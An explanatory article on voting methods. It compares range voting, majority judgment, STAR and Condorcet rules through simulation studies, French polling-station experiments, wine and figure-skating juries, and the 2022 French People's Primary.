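*STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023) uses the clustered model to compare seven methods. Range voting and majority judgment are not among them, but the study is useful because its polls depend on the voters' opinions. Before each election, the program polls the artificial voters on which candidates they approve of, with a random error of about five percentage points. The voters then use this poll to judge who can win.

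In 10,000 simulated electorates with six candidates, STAR and Smith/Minimax had the highest VSE scores. Smith/Minimax is a Condorcet method that applies minimax to the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. Strategic voting nearly doubled the regret of plurality voting in Smith's study, but in these simulations, paying attention to the polls raised voter satisfaction under plurality voting and every other method where doing so helped the individual voter. The difference makes sense because abandoning a hopeless favourite for a popular compromise can help the electorate as a whole.

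Wolk and colleagues also measured how much voters gain by voting tactically. The program takes a group of voters who might benefit and switches their ballots one at a time, starting with the voter who has the most to gain, until the winner changes. It then calculates what the deciding voter gained or lost, as a percentage of the gap between that voter's favourite and an average candidate. The average gain from supporting the lesser evil was 14% under plurality voting and 3% under instant-runoff voting. Approval voters gained up to 10% by setting their approval cutoff between the two most popular candidates. Under STAR, the best tactic was to exaggerate some scores upwards, which gained voters only 2%. No tactic helped on average under Smith/Minimax.

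The results stayed broadly similar with other voter models, with three to 12 candidates, and with more accurate polls. The study discloses that Wolk directs an organisation that campaigns for STAR.

*A Satisficing Voter Model*, an online simulation, uses strategies based on Quinn's and lets voters be unsure of their own preferences. When every voter is strategic, range voting, approval voting, STAR and Condorcet methods all seem to come close to the best possible result, though the simulation warns that its strategies may contain mistakes. This is further evidence that the collapse in Smith's study depends on his polls.

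### Total utility against resistance to tactics

Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, scored 54 voting rules on two measures. The first is how often the candidate with the highest total utility wins when everyone votes honestly. The second is how often no group of voters could elect someone they all prefer by changing their ballots, if all other voters kept theirs the same.

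Their main data come from 610 German surveys between 1977 and 2008, in which people rated politicians on a numerical scale. Every possible set of three politicians in a survey became an election, which produced 126,637 elections. The ratings served as utilities:

| | Elects the candidate with the highest total | No group can gain by changing its votes |
|---|---|---|
| Range voting, ratings as given | 100% | 18.1% |
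| Range voting, ratings stretched | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 84.6% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5% | 98.0% |
| Plurality voting | 90.3% | 77.5% |

Condorcet-Hare elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. The study did not test majority judgment.

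The 100% for range voting is by design, because the ballots and the utilities are the same numbers. This is also the version of range voting most open to tactics, since many people leave part of the scale unused and can gain influence by exaggerating. If everyone stretches their ratings to fill the scale, the advantage over Condorcet-Hare shrinks to about a third of a percentage point, while 30% of elections are still open to tactics, compared with 2% under Condorcet-Hare. Green-Armytage and colleagues conclude that Condorcet-Hare offers the best combination of total utility under honest voting and resistance to tactics, unless one cares far more about the former.

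The simulations gave similar results whether they used American survey data, an eight-dimensional political map, or a model in which every split of the voters among the possible rankings is equally likely. Results from a one-dimensional map and from independent random utilities fitted the pattern less well, but Green-Armytage and colleagues consider both models less realistic.

Instant-runoff voting does very well in this study and very badly in Smith's because the two studies measure different things. Smith asks what happens if everybody follows the polls, whether or not it helps them. Green-Armytage and colleagues ask whether any group could gain by departing from an honest vote, and under instant-runoff voting such a group seldom exists. Their measure shows only whether a successful tactic exists, not how many people would have to cooperate, how likely they are to try or whether their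 opponents could respond.

### Simulations that favour Condorcet methods

Darlington also places voters and candidates on a political map. He cites Tideman and Plassmann's study of hundreds of real elections, which found that such maps fit the data much better than a model in which candidates differ only in general excellence. He ran five tests of how well each rule picks the best winner, with particular attention to elections that have no Condorcet winner. Minimax won all five by wide margins. He concludes that Condorcet methods are consistently better than the alternatives, including range voting and majority judgment.

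*A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, published by the research firm Mathematica, also reports a consistent gap between Condorcet methods and the rest, with little difference among the Condorcet methods. Plurality and instant-runoff voting did worse on every measure. The study leaves strategic voting for later work.

Condorcet methods do somewhat better when simulations place voters and candidates on a political map. If the electorate is large and opinions spread evenly in all directions around a centre, the candidate nearest the centre beats every rival head to head. That candidate also has the highest total utility, because their average distance to voters is the shortest. A Condorcet method can then elect the best candidate without measuring how strongly voters feel. Independent random utilities have no such centre, so a rule that doesn't measure strength of feeling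 misses the best candidate more often.

### Aims other than total utility

Most of these studies treat the highest total utility as the best result. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, consider a whole family of aims. If *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>n</sub> are the voters' utilities from a candidate, that candidate's score is

((*u*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *u*<sub>n</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>.

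With *p* = 1, the score is the average utility, so the candidate with the highest total utility is best. As *p* approaches 0, the score approaches the *n*-th root of the product of the utilities, known as Nash welfare, which penalises a candidate who leaves some voters with very little utility. As *p* falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the utility of the worst-off voter.

Armstrong and Mattei look for the best rule when voters submit rankings and have random utilities, with no candidate favoured in advance. They prove that, for any fixed *p*, no rule based on rankings does better in large electorates than one that gives a fixed number of points for each place. The points for a place depend on the average utility of the candidate a voter puts there, after a transformation that depends on *p*.

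The best points system for total utility is the Borda count when utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, as in Laplace's argument. For Nash welfare, each place earns the average logarithm of the utility of a candidate ranked there. With three candidates and the same random utilities, this makes second place worth two thirds as much as first, compared with half under the Borda count. If only the worst-off voter matters, the best points system gives one point for every place except the last.

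These theorems don't cover grade ballots, but the aim matters there too. Suppose three voters honestly grade A at 10, 10 and 1 and B at 6, 6 and 6, and their grades equal their utilities. Range voting elects A by total grades of 21 to 18, and majority judgment elects A by median grades of 10 to 6. However, B has higher Nash welfare (6 × 6 × 6 = 216, against 10 × 10 × 1 = 100) and is better for the worst-off voter.

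## Experiments with real voters

Simulated voters grade candidates however the programmer decides. To see what real voters do, French researchers have set up unofficial second votes at polling stations during presidential elections since 2002. People who have just voted officially can go to another table and fill in an experimental ballot behind a curtain.

### Majority judgment in Orsay

Balinski and Laraki tested majority judgment in April 2007, as they describe in *Election by Majority Judgment* (2011). They chose three of the 12 voting precincts in Orsay, a town about 22 km from the centre of Paris, and explained the rules in advance by letter, in the town's magazine and at a public meeting. Of the 2,360 people who voted officially in those precincts, 1,752 (74%) took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid.

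The ballot listed the 12 presidential candidates and offered six grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and To Reject. A blank counted as To Reject. Voters gave few high grades. The average ballot had 0.69 Excellents, 1.25 Very Goods, 1.50 Goods, 1.74 Acceptables, 2.27 Poors and 4.55 To Rejects. Only 52% of voters gave anyone an Excellent, and a third gave their highest grade to two or more candidates.

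These are the results for the four main candidates and the Green candidate, Dominique Voynet. The last column counts the same ballots by range voting, with 5 points for an Excellent, 4 for a Very Good and so on down to 0:

| | Official vote, France | Official vote, Orsay precincts | Majority judgment | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou (centre) | 18.6% | 25.5% | 1st, Good+ | 3.04 |
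| Ségolène Royal (Socialist) | 25.9% | 29.9% | 2nd, Good− | 2.77 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (right) | 31.2% | 29.0% | 3rd, Good− | 2.48 |
| Dominique Voynet (Green) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 4th, Acceptable− | 1.78 |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 10.4% | 5.9% | 12th, To Reject | 0.70 |

Sarkozy received the most Excellents, from 19.1% of voters, but 28.2% rejected him, compared with 7.4% who rejected Bayrou. Le Pen fell from fourth place to last because 74.4% rejected him. Range voting puts the first eight candidates in the same order as majority judgment, but Le Pen 11th. If a voter who graded two candidates equally counts as half a vote for each, Bayrou is also the Condorcet winner on these ballots, beating Royal 56% to 44% and Sarkozy 60% to 40%.

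The same calculation gives Royal 52.3% against Sarkozy. In the real runoff two weeks later, she won 51.3% in these precincts, so the participants' grades fit the vote there well.

Bayrou was much more popular in Orsay than in France as a whole, so his victory there is weak evidence of how the rest of the country would have voted. Royal won one of the three precincts under majority judgment, although Bayrou would have beaten her there head to head by 53.5% to 46.5%.

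To get closer to the national picture, Balinski and Laraki selected 501 ballots whose first choices matched the national result. They then drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots from these and counted each sample by several rules:

| | Bayrou wins | Sarkozy wins | Royal wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality voting | 0 | 9,022 | 977 |
| Two-round voting | 98 | 8,197 | 1,146 |
| Approval voting, Very Good or better | 658 | 7,947 | 467 |
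| Majority judgment | 4,326 | 5,065 | 606 |
| Condorcet | 8,329 | 974 | 142 |
| Range voting | 9,463 | 239 | 139 |
| Approval voting, Good or better | 9,465 | 40 | 23 |
| Borda count | 9,976 | 0 | 12 |

The remaining samples produced ties or cycles. From the same grades, Bayrou wins 95% of the samples under range voting and 43% under majority judgment. Balinski and Laraki count this in favour of majority judgment. They think a rule that nearly always elects centrists would push every candidate towards the centre, while one that never elects them would split society into two blocs. But polls before the election suggested that Bayrou was the Condorcet winner nationally too, so supporters of Condorcet methods would see most of Sarkozy's 5,065 wins as errors. All the samples also come from one town's ballots, and although their first choices match the country's, their other grades may not.

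### Testing the rules against exaggeration

Balinski and Laraki also used the Orsay ballots to test how easily the runner-up's supporters could change a result. For each rule they found the winner and the runner-up in a random sample, and then changed some ballots to raise the runner-up and lower the winner as far as possible. In one version, everyone who graded the runner-up at least two levels above the winner exaggerates. In the other, 30% of all those who preferred the runner-up do so. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples, each of 201 ballots, in which the winner lost:

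| | All ballots, two-level gap | All ballots, 30% of supporters | Matched ballots, two-level gap | Matched ballots, 30% of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range voting | 98% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda count | 81% | 97% | 92% | 99% |
| Plurality voting | 87% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| Condorcet | 62% | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| Approval voting, Good or better | 36% | 52% | 96% | 98% |
| Approval voting, Very Good or better | 20% | 25% | 93% | 93% |
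| Majority judgment | 26% | 38% | 75% | 64% |

"Matched ballots" are the 501 that resemble the national vote. The two-round system isn't in the table because these tactics can't change its result.

Balinski and Laraki conclude that the figures "clearly show" majority judgment to be the most stable of the rules. It does much better than range voting everywhere, but approval voting with the stricter threshold does better than majority judgment when the samples come from all the ballots. In samples of 101 ballots, when 30% of supporters exaggerated, the Condorcet winner lost only 17% of the time, compared with 39% for the majority judgment winner. With 201 ballots, the Condorcet winner lost 82% of the time, an increase that the larger sample doesn't obviously explain. Even majority judgment fails in most of the samples that resemble France. The test is also one-sided, since the winner's supporters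 never respond.

In a milder scenario, Royal's supporters try to overtake Bayrou in the three precincts together. About 33% of voters graded her above him, but 9% could not help her further because they had already given her at least a Very Good and him at most an Acceptable. If 38% of the others exaggerated, Bayrou would still win narrowly. Both candidates would have a Good+, with 42.2% of voters grading him above Good, compared with 42.0% for her.

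### Which candidates gain

Other teams tested rules that add up grades. In 2007 Antoinette Baujard and Herrade Igersheim tested approval voting and a scale of 0, 1, 2 at six polling stations in Alsace, Normandy and Mayenne, where 2,836 people took part. Bayrou came third in the official vote at those stations but first in approvals, with 49.7% to Sarkozy's 45.2% and Royal's 43.7%. Le Pen's rank changed even more in a 2002 approval experiment, from third of 16 candidates in the official vote at its six polling stations to 11th in approvals.

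*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014) reports a larger comparison at five polling stations during the first round in 2012. Of the 4,319 official voters, 2,340 (54%) took part. Each participant used approval voting and one longer scale, which was −1, 0, 1 in Louvigny, near Caen; 0, 1, 2 in Saint-Étienne; and 0 to 20, the scale used in French schools, in Strasbourg.

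The participants were not typical of France. About 41% of those who reported their official vote had chosen François Hollande, who won 33% at these polling stations and 29% nationally. The researchers therefore used only the 1,294 ballots with a usable report of the official vote, and weighted them to match the national result. These are the adjusted figures for the six leading candidates:

| | Official vote | Approvals | Official rank | Approval rank | Rank on 0, 1, 2 | Rank on 0 to 20 | Rank on −1, 0, 1 |
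|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Hollande | 28.6% | 49.4% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nicolas Sarkozy | 27.2% | 40.5% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Marine Le Pen | 17.9% | 27.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 11.1% | 39.1% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| François Bayrou | 9.1% | 39.2% | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Eva Joly | 2.3% | 26.7% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Hollande wins every time, but the order of the candidates behind him changes. Baujard and colleagues call Sarkozy and Le Pen "exclusive" candidates, who arouse strong feelings for and against. They call Hollande, Bayrou and the left-wing Mélenchon "inclusive", because many people who vote for another candidate also like them. Among those who officially voted for another candidate, 33% approved of Bayrou, 31% of Mélenchon and 30% of Hollande, but only 19% approved of Sarkozy and 12% of Le Pen. A grade ballot counts this secondary support,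 which a vote for a single name leaves out.

Tactical voting in the official election also contributed to the difference. On the scale from 0 to 20, 8.8% of voters gave their highest grade to someone other than the candidate they had officially voted for. Half of these voters had voted for Hollande. He therefore gained from tactical votes under the official system and from his broad appeal under the other systems.

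Baujard and colleagues stress that parties might choose different candidates and platforms if the voting rule changed, so these figures don't predict what an election under evaluative voting would look like. An exclusive candidate, for example, would have good reason to become less divisive.

### How the scale changes the result

Adding 1 to every grade on the scale −1, 0, 1 turns it into 0, 1, 2 and can't change the order of the candidates' totals. But it can change how people vote. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, compared the two scales after this conversion:

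| | Average on 0, 1, 2 | Average on −1, 0, 1, plus 1 | Top grades on 0, 1, 2 | Top grades on −1, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollande | 0.94 | 1.14 | 36.3% | 39.8% |
| Bayrou | 0.91 | 1.11 | 26.1% | 30.0% |
| Sarkozy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| Le Pen | 0.67 | 0.66 | 27.0% | 23.1% |
| Joly | 0.46 | 0.83 | 8.0% | 20.4% |
| Cheminade | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.5% | 3.3% |

When the scale includes a negative grade, the scores of Sarkozy and Le Pen hardly change, but those of the inclusive candidates rise, and the little-known Jacques Cheminade's score more than quadruples. Part of the rise comes from blanks, which counted as 0 on both scales, because a 0 hurts a candidate less when there is a grade below it. The researchers can't tell from the ballots which zeros were blanks and which were deliberate.

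But blanks can't explain why Joly's share of top grades more than doubled. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, only one grade is positive, and 73% of voters approved only of candidates to whom they gave it. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, 53% of voters also approved of at least one candidate to whom they gave a 1. Voters also seem reluctant to give a negative grade to someone they don't actively dislike. Surveys had already found a similar reluctance among people rating their own success in life.

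Le Pen does worse because voters who oppose her readily give her a −1. She receives more top grades than any of the minor candidates, but also so many more −1s that three of them overtake her. She would finish ahead of all the minor candidates only if the top grade were worth at least 7.5 points instead of 1. A scale with negative grades could in principle elect somebody whom most voters don't know, although Cheminade still came last in 2012.

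The length of the scale mattered less. When the researchers grouped grades on the 0 to 20 scale into three equal bands, 59.7% were low, 23.3% were in the middle and 17.0% were high. On the 0, 1, 2 scale, the figures were 60.7%, 22.3% and 17.1%. About two thirds of the grades in Strasbourg were 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The researchers suggest that nine levels might suit most voters better than 21.

Fewer voters tied candidates at the top when the scale was longer. On the −1, 0, 1 scale, 65.5% of voters gave their official choice the same top grade as at least one other candidate. This fell to 53.4% on the 0, 1, 2 scale and to 13.1% on the 0 to 20 scale. Balinski and Laraki took the many ties at the top in the Orsay experiment as evidence that voters don't have a ranked list in mind, but some of those ties probably came from having only six grades.

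Each scale was used in a different place, so differences between the scales' results could partly reflect differences between Louvigny, Saint-Étienne and Strasbourg. The weights correct only for how people voted, and some are large. Each ballot from a Le Pen voter counted 4.67 times in Strasbourg, 3.62 times in Louvigny and 1.23 times in Saint-Étienne. A few unusual ballots could therefore have changed her results considerably.

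Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) are more critical of long scales in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*. They find that longer scales and negative grades both give minor candidates a questionable advantage and tend to weaken the principle that every vote should count equally.

### From polling stations to representative samples

In 2017 the French project, called Voter Autrement ("Voting Differently"), expanded to 6,358 participants at polling stations in five cities, according to the data paper *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* (2019). Another 37,739 people took part online. The large number of volunteers doesn't correct for self-selection. People who seek out a website about voting methods probably differ from the electorate even more than those who stop at a table after voting.

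The dataset *Voter Autrement 2022* (2026) covers a 2022 test of majority judgment, evaluative voting and approval voting at polling stations in Strasbourg. An online version with 2,308 participants also included instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and pairwise comparisons. It has a separate dataset with the same name.

A third experiment that year addressed the sampling problem. Lebon, Baujard and colleagues explain in *Dataset Description* that it surveyed 1,972 people, from a sample designed to represent the French population, in the ten days before the first round. All of them used approval voting. Then 1,002 used evaluative voting with the grades −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and 970 used majority judgment with six verbal grades from "To reject" to "Excellent". Both groups had the same number of grades, and a blank counted as the lowest grade, so this is a fairer test of verbal against numerical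 grades than comparing Orsay with Strasbourg. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of words, because the numerical scale included a negative grade and the two groups knew their ballots would be counted under different rules.

Similar surveys exist outside France. *Votare Altrimenti 2022* (Marsilio, 2026) provides data from 1,021 Italians, selected to match the population by region, age and gender, who tried approval, ranked, score and evaluative voting just before the 2022 general election. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2021) uses a survey conducted in the United States before the 2016 presidential election and covers plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting. A better sample makes it easier to generalise, but respondents still know that their answers won't affect the result.

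### How many voters use only the extremes

In theory, a tactical range voter in a large election uses only the top and bottom grades. Very few participants did this. In Orsay only 3% of ballots contained fewer than three different grades, so at most 3% used only Excellent and To Reject. In 2012, 2.2% of voters in Louvigny, 6.5% in Saint-Étienne and 3.9% in Strasbourg gave one candidate the top grade and all the others the bottom one. By comparison, 25.4% of approval voters in that experiment approved of just one candidate.

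Unlike Smith's honest voters, many people didn't even stretch their grades to fill the scale. In Strasbourg only 2.9% of all grades were 20s. Each ballot had ten candidates, so at least seven in ten voters, after weighting, gave nobody a 20. This may be because French teachers rarely give a 20. In a binding range voting election on this scale, anyone who exaggerated would have more influence than these voters.

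The hardest question for these experiments is whether people would exaggerate more in a binding election. Balinski and Laraki say that the Orsay voters had no reason to grade tactically, and that some would have done so if the vote had counted. Baujard and colleagues asked participants to treat the experimental vote like a real one. They assume that the usual mix of honest and tactical voters did so, but accept that they can't prove it. If Balinski and Laraki are right, the ballots are good evidence of what people think of the candidates, but not of how they would grade them in a binding election.

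Some people vote tactically in official elections. In a poll on election day in 2007, 31% of Royal's voters, 25% of Sarkozy's and 22% of Bayrou's said that tactics had mattered most in their choice. In *Not-so-strategic voters*, Baujard and Lebon (2022) use the 2017 polling-station experiment to estimate that less than 7% of votes were insincere and tactical. When voters had to choose between expressing their views and influencing the result, they were twice as likely to express their views as to vote tactically. The two sources measure different things, because the poll asked voters about their motives while the study compared their ballots, and a tactical voter may still choose a favourite.

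Researchers can give laboratory participants a reason to vote tactically by assigning them preferences and rewarding them according to the result. Baujard and colleagues cite their team's 2016 comparison of laboratory and polling-station behaviour as a sign that tactical voting may not be a central issue when people grade politicians in elections. This is plausible, because participants with assigned preferences have no convictions to express. But the polling-station votes also had no consequences, so the comparison can't separate the effect of political conviction from the effect of having nothing to win.

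### Whether voters mean the same thing by a grade

Majority judgment depends on voters having a common language of grades. Balinski and Laraki tested this in Orsay by checking whether different groups used each grade equally often. The three precincts used the grades very similarly. The average ballot in each had 0.7 grades of Excellent and between 4.3 and 4.8 of To Reject. Random samples of 50 or 100 ballots were also much alike.

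This is weak evidence that the grades had a shared meaning. If half the voters in every precinct are strict and half are lenient, the precincts will have similar averages, even though a strict voter's Good means the same as a lenient voter's Excellent. Random samples from one pile of ballots will resemble each other whatever the voters mean by the grades. Balinski and Laraki also point to the accurate estimate of the runoff, but that requires only that voters give a higher grade to the candidate they prefer, not that they agree on what "Good" means.

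A poll in March 2007 provides better evidence that the question on the ballot matters. In that poll, 60% of people said Bayrou would be a good president, but only 33% said they wanted him to win. The figures were 59% and 29% for Sarkozy, and 49% and 36% for Royal. A ballot that asks for a judgment of merit can therefore get very different answers from one that asks whom the voter wants.

Balinski and Laraki argue that bare numbers encourage voters to compare candidates with each other. In the 2007 experiment with the scale 0, 1, 2, the average ballot had 1.68 twos. That is closer to the average number of candidates who shared a voter's highest grade in Orsay (1.64) than to the number who got an Excellent (0.69) or at least a Very Good (1.94). They infer that a 2 meant "one of my favourites" rather than a fixed level of merit. The match is suggestive, but the averages come from different towns.

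They make a similar argument about approval voting. Voters approved of 19.7% of the candidates in 2002 and 19.4% in 2007, although the candidates were different, which suggests that people pick out the best fifth of any field. In 2012, however, the average voter approved of 2.58 of the ten candidates, or about 26%.

### Whether voters understand and like the method

*How People Understand Voting Rules*, by Baujard, Brunetti and colleagues, divides understanding a voting rule into three parts: knowing how to fill in the ballot, how the votes are counted and how to vote tactically. Because a correctly completed ballot is evidence of only the first part, their laboratory study of evaluative voting and majority judgment uses both comprehension questions and votes with incentives.

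Voters at polling stations generally managed to grade the candidates without difficulty. Most people in Orsay needed about a minute to grade 12 candidates, and only 19 of the 1,752 ballots were unusable. In 2012, the share of blank or invalid evaluative ballots was 1.2% with the scale (−1, 0, 1), 3.4% with (0, 1, 2) and 6.6% with 0 to 20. Contradictions were also more common with the longest scale. In Strasbourg, where it was used, 8.9% of voters approved of one candidate but not of another whom they graded higher, compared with fewer than 4% in the other two places. Most of these contradictions involved small differences in grades.

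Ranking candidates seems to be harder than grading them. When researchers asked voters in the northern town of Faches-Thumesnil to rank the same 12 candidates in 2007, 60% of official voters took part, 7% of their ballots were invalid, and only 41% of the valid ballots ranked all 12. In Orsay, voters left an average of 0.5 of the 12 candidates ungraded.

Participants also seem to enjoy grading. The Orsay team had the impression that people liked giving an opinion of every candidate, and several participants said the experiment had persuaded them to vote for the first time. But voters who disliked grading could decline to take part, as 26% of voters did in Orsay and 46% in 2012, so the participants' enthusiasm doesn't show how popular grading would be with the whole electorate.

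Baujard and colleagues report that people in the French field and online experiments prefer grading to rules that let them express less. They also prefer longer scales, up to a point, and scales that include negative grades. In the team's later work, these same features helped minor candidates and made votes count less equally.

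## Use in juries, primaries and public votes

Voters in the French polling-station experiments knew that their grades couldn't affect the election result. Elsewhere, grades have helped decide medals, nominations and public spending, but seldom who takes public office.

### A wine competition near Bordeaux

Balinski and Laraki ran their first practical test on working wine juries at Les Citadelles du Vin, a competition held in the Bordeaux region from 15 to 17 June 2006. Sixty judges, in juries of up to five, tasted 1,247 wines.

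Wine competitions usually add up points. For each wine, a judge fills in an official tasting sheet with 14 attributes, each worth from 0 to 6 or 8 points, and the sum determines whether the wine gets a gold, silver or bronze medal or none. Balinski and Laraki cite the complaint that this favours wines with no faults over exceptional ones. They also report strong evidence that judges first choose the overall result they want and then fill in points that add up to it.

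The judges in the trial completed the sheets as usual, but they also graded each wine as a whole as Excellent, Very Good, Good, Average or Mediocre, and they preferred the overall grading. A preliminary evaluation by J. Blouin found that the majority-grade distinguished the wines correctly and suited the competition better than the old system. Blouin was not neutral, since the new edition of the wine-tasting handbook he co-wrote had just described majority judgment. Nobody knows a wine's true grade, so the meaning of "correctly" is also unclear.

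The judges used only three of the five levels for 97% of their grades, and Blouin recommended a longer scale. Balinski and Laraki concluded that judges, and perhaps voters, avoid the highest and lowest grades.

Many wines must have tied. Because 97% of the grades fell in those three levels, more than 1,000 wines must have received no other grades, and a jury of five can combine three grades in only 21 ways. Even the full majority-ranking can't separate wines with identical grades. These ties do little harm in a competition that awards medals by class, but they would be a serious problem in one that needed a single winner.

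### Figure skating after the 2002 Olympics

Figure skating judges have more at stake, because they may want to help a particular competitor. At the 2002 Winter Olympics in Salt Lake City, five of the nine judges placed a Russian pair first and the other four placed a Canadian pair first. One judge said she had been pressured to favour the Russians, though she later took this back. Olympic officials gave the Canadians a gold medal as well. Balinski and Laraki cite the case as an example of a judge who manipulated the result for reasons unrelated to the skating.

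A median would not have prevented this. If nine judges split five to four over which of two pairs should be first and which second, one judge in the majority can reverse the result by swapping the two pairs, whether the count uses the median place, the average place or a majority vote.

In 2004 the sport replaced median ranks with grades. Judges now grade each element of a performance, and the count drops the highest and lowest grades before averaging the rest. Suppose five judges give an element 9, 8, 8, 7 and 7, and one or both of the judges who gave an 8 dishonestly change it to 0:

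| | Average | Trimmed average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest grades | 7.8 | 7.67 | 8 |
| One judge changes 8 to 0 | 6.2 | 7.33 | 7 |
| Both judges change 8 to 0 | 4.6 | 4.67 | 7 |

Trimming works well against one dishonest judge but doesn't remove all of that judge's influence, because an honest 7 now counts in place of the 8. It offers little protection against two dishonest judges, since it drops only one of their zeros. The median moves further than the trimmed average with one dishonest judge but holds steady with two.

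### The French People's Primary of 2022

The best-known political use of majority judgment is the Primaire populaire, or People's Primary, of January 2022. Activists from outside the parties organised it to unite the French left behind one candidate in that year's presidential election. Lefebvre (2022) explains in *Les primaires* that the organisers presented majority judgment as a way to avoid the tactical voting seen in ordinary primaries.

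Supporters first nominated people on a website, whether or not those people wanted to run. Christiane Taubira, a former justice minister, received the most nominations, about 34,600, and agreed to take part less than three weeks before the vote. Three of the seven people on the final ballot, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the Green Yannick Jadot and the Socialist Anne Hidalgo, had refused to take part and asked the organisers, without success, to remove their names.

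Between 27 and 30 January, 392,738 of the 466,895 people who had registered (84%) voted online. The Greens' primary a few months earlier had drawn 104,772 voters, according to The Connexion's *Christiane Taubira wins the French left’s citizen vote* (2022). But Lefebvre notes that about two million people had voted in the Socialist primary of 2017.

Voters gave every candidate one of five grades. The last column counts the same grades by range voting, with 4 points for a Very Good, 3 for a Good and so on down to 0:

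| | Very Good | Good | Fairly Good | Acceptable | Insufficient | Majority-grade | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiane Taubira | 49.41% | 18.01% | 11.68% | 7.91% | 12.99% | Good+ | 2.83 |
| Yannick Jadot | 21.57% | 23.11% | 20.57% | 15.54% | 19.21% | Fairly Good+ | 2.12 |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 20.49% | 15.33% | 16.73% | 18.29% | 29.16% | Fairly Good− | 1.80 |
| Pierre Larrouturou | 13.37% | 14.53% | 19.42% | 18.11% | 34.58% | Acceptable+ | 1.54 |
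| Anne Hidalgo | 6.33% | 13.35% | 20.70% | 23.80% | 35.81% | Acceptable+ | 1.31 |
| Charlotte Marchandise | 3.41% | 8.93% | 19.59% | 21.87% | 46.20% | Acceptable− | 1.01 |
| Anna Agueb-Porterie | 2.86% | 7.34% | 18.19% | 21.05% | 50.56% | Insufficient | 0.91 |

Taubira won easily. The Italian site Terzogiornale compared the results to a school report and said that Hidalgo, the mayor of Paris, had finished behind the unknown Larrouturou.

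Both rules put the seven candidates in the same order. No other set of points would change that order, because each candidate's grades dominate those of everyone lower in the table. For example, 67% of voters graded Taubira Good or better, compared with 45% for Jadot, and she was also ahead of him at every other level. The primary therefore doesn't show whether medians or totals choose better winners. The Connexion wrongly reported that the rule elected the candidate with the best average grade, though Taubira also had the best average.

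### Could a majority have preferred Jadot?

The organisers published how many of each grade every candidate received, but not the individual ballots. Renard (2023), in *Faut-il se méfier du jugement majoritaire ?*, points out that these totals don't show which of two candidates more voters preferred. Using estimated percentages, and splitting voters who graded two candidates equally, Renard constructs one set of ballots on which 54% prefer Jadot to Taubira and another on which 51% prefer Mélenchon to Taubira.

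With the exact percentages in the table, the same method of counting gives Jadot at most 52.4% against Taubira, and Mélenchon at most 51.8%. No other candidate could have beaten her.

Even a narrow win for Jadot would require a very unusual pattern of ballots. He would reach 52.4% if, for example, everyone who gave Taubira less than a Very Good had graded him higher than her. That would require all the voters who graded her Good to have graded him Very Good, and none of the 13% who graded her Insufficient to have graded him Insufficient too. Some people probably disliked both candidates, so Taubira was very likely the majority's choice as well. Renard's remedy of publishing anonymous ballots, or letting an independent body analyse them, is still sensible because it would settle the question.

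### Why the result united nobody

AP reported that many of the left's main presidential candidates would not respect the result because they objected to how the organisers had set up the vote. International Business Times described the vote as non-binding and unofficial. Taubira asked the other candidates to unite behind her, but Mélenchon, Jadot, Hidalgo and the Communist Fabien Roussel all stayed in the race, so the primary had added a candidate without removing any.

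National polls also gave Taubira's rivals little reason to withdraw. The Irish Times' *‘Popular primary’ does nothing to mitigate shambles on French left* cites an OpinionWay poll published the day after the vote, which put Mélenchon at 10%, Taubira and Jadot at 5% each, and Hidalgo at 3%.

The grades could still be right, because the primary's voters were volunteers judging seven candidates, whereas the poll covered the whole electorate and let each person name only one. The volunteers wanted the left to unite, and Taubira was the only well-known candidate who had agreed to take part. They may have given her higher grades for this and lower grades to those who refused. Supporters of Mélenchon or Jadot also had little reason to vote in a contest their candidate had rejected.

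To run for president, a candidate needs endorsements from 500 elected officials, and Taubira had 181 when she withdrew on 2 March. The organisers then backed Mélenchon, who had come third in their vote, and he won 22% in the first round of the election. The party candidates had never agreed to enter the primary, and no counting method could have made them accept it.

Thomas Clay, a law professor who had overseen the 2017 Socialist primary, told The Connexion that the People's Primary was an "interesting democratic innovation" and expected parties to copy it. But the Socialists and their ally Place Publique chose a two-round vote for their joint primary for the 2027 presidential election (Journal du Net, *Le Parti socialiste et Place publique ratifient un accord sur leur primaire*, 2026). Raphaël Glucksmann won it in the first round in October 2026, with 66% of the vote (Vignal, *Primaire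 de la gauche*, 2026).

### Other French uses of majority judgment

An earlier online primary, LaPrimaire.org, also used majority judgment. It set out in 2016 to find a candidate from outside the parties for the 2017 presidential election. Charlotte Marchandise won but, like Taubira, didn't collect the 500 endorsements needed to get on the official ballot. She later came sixth in the People's Primary.

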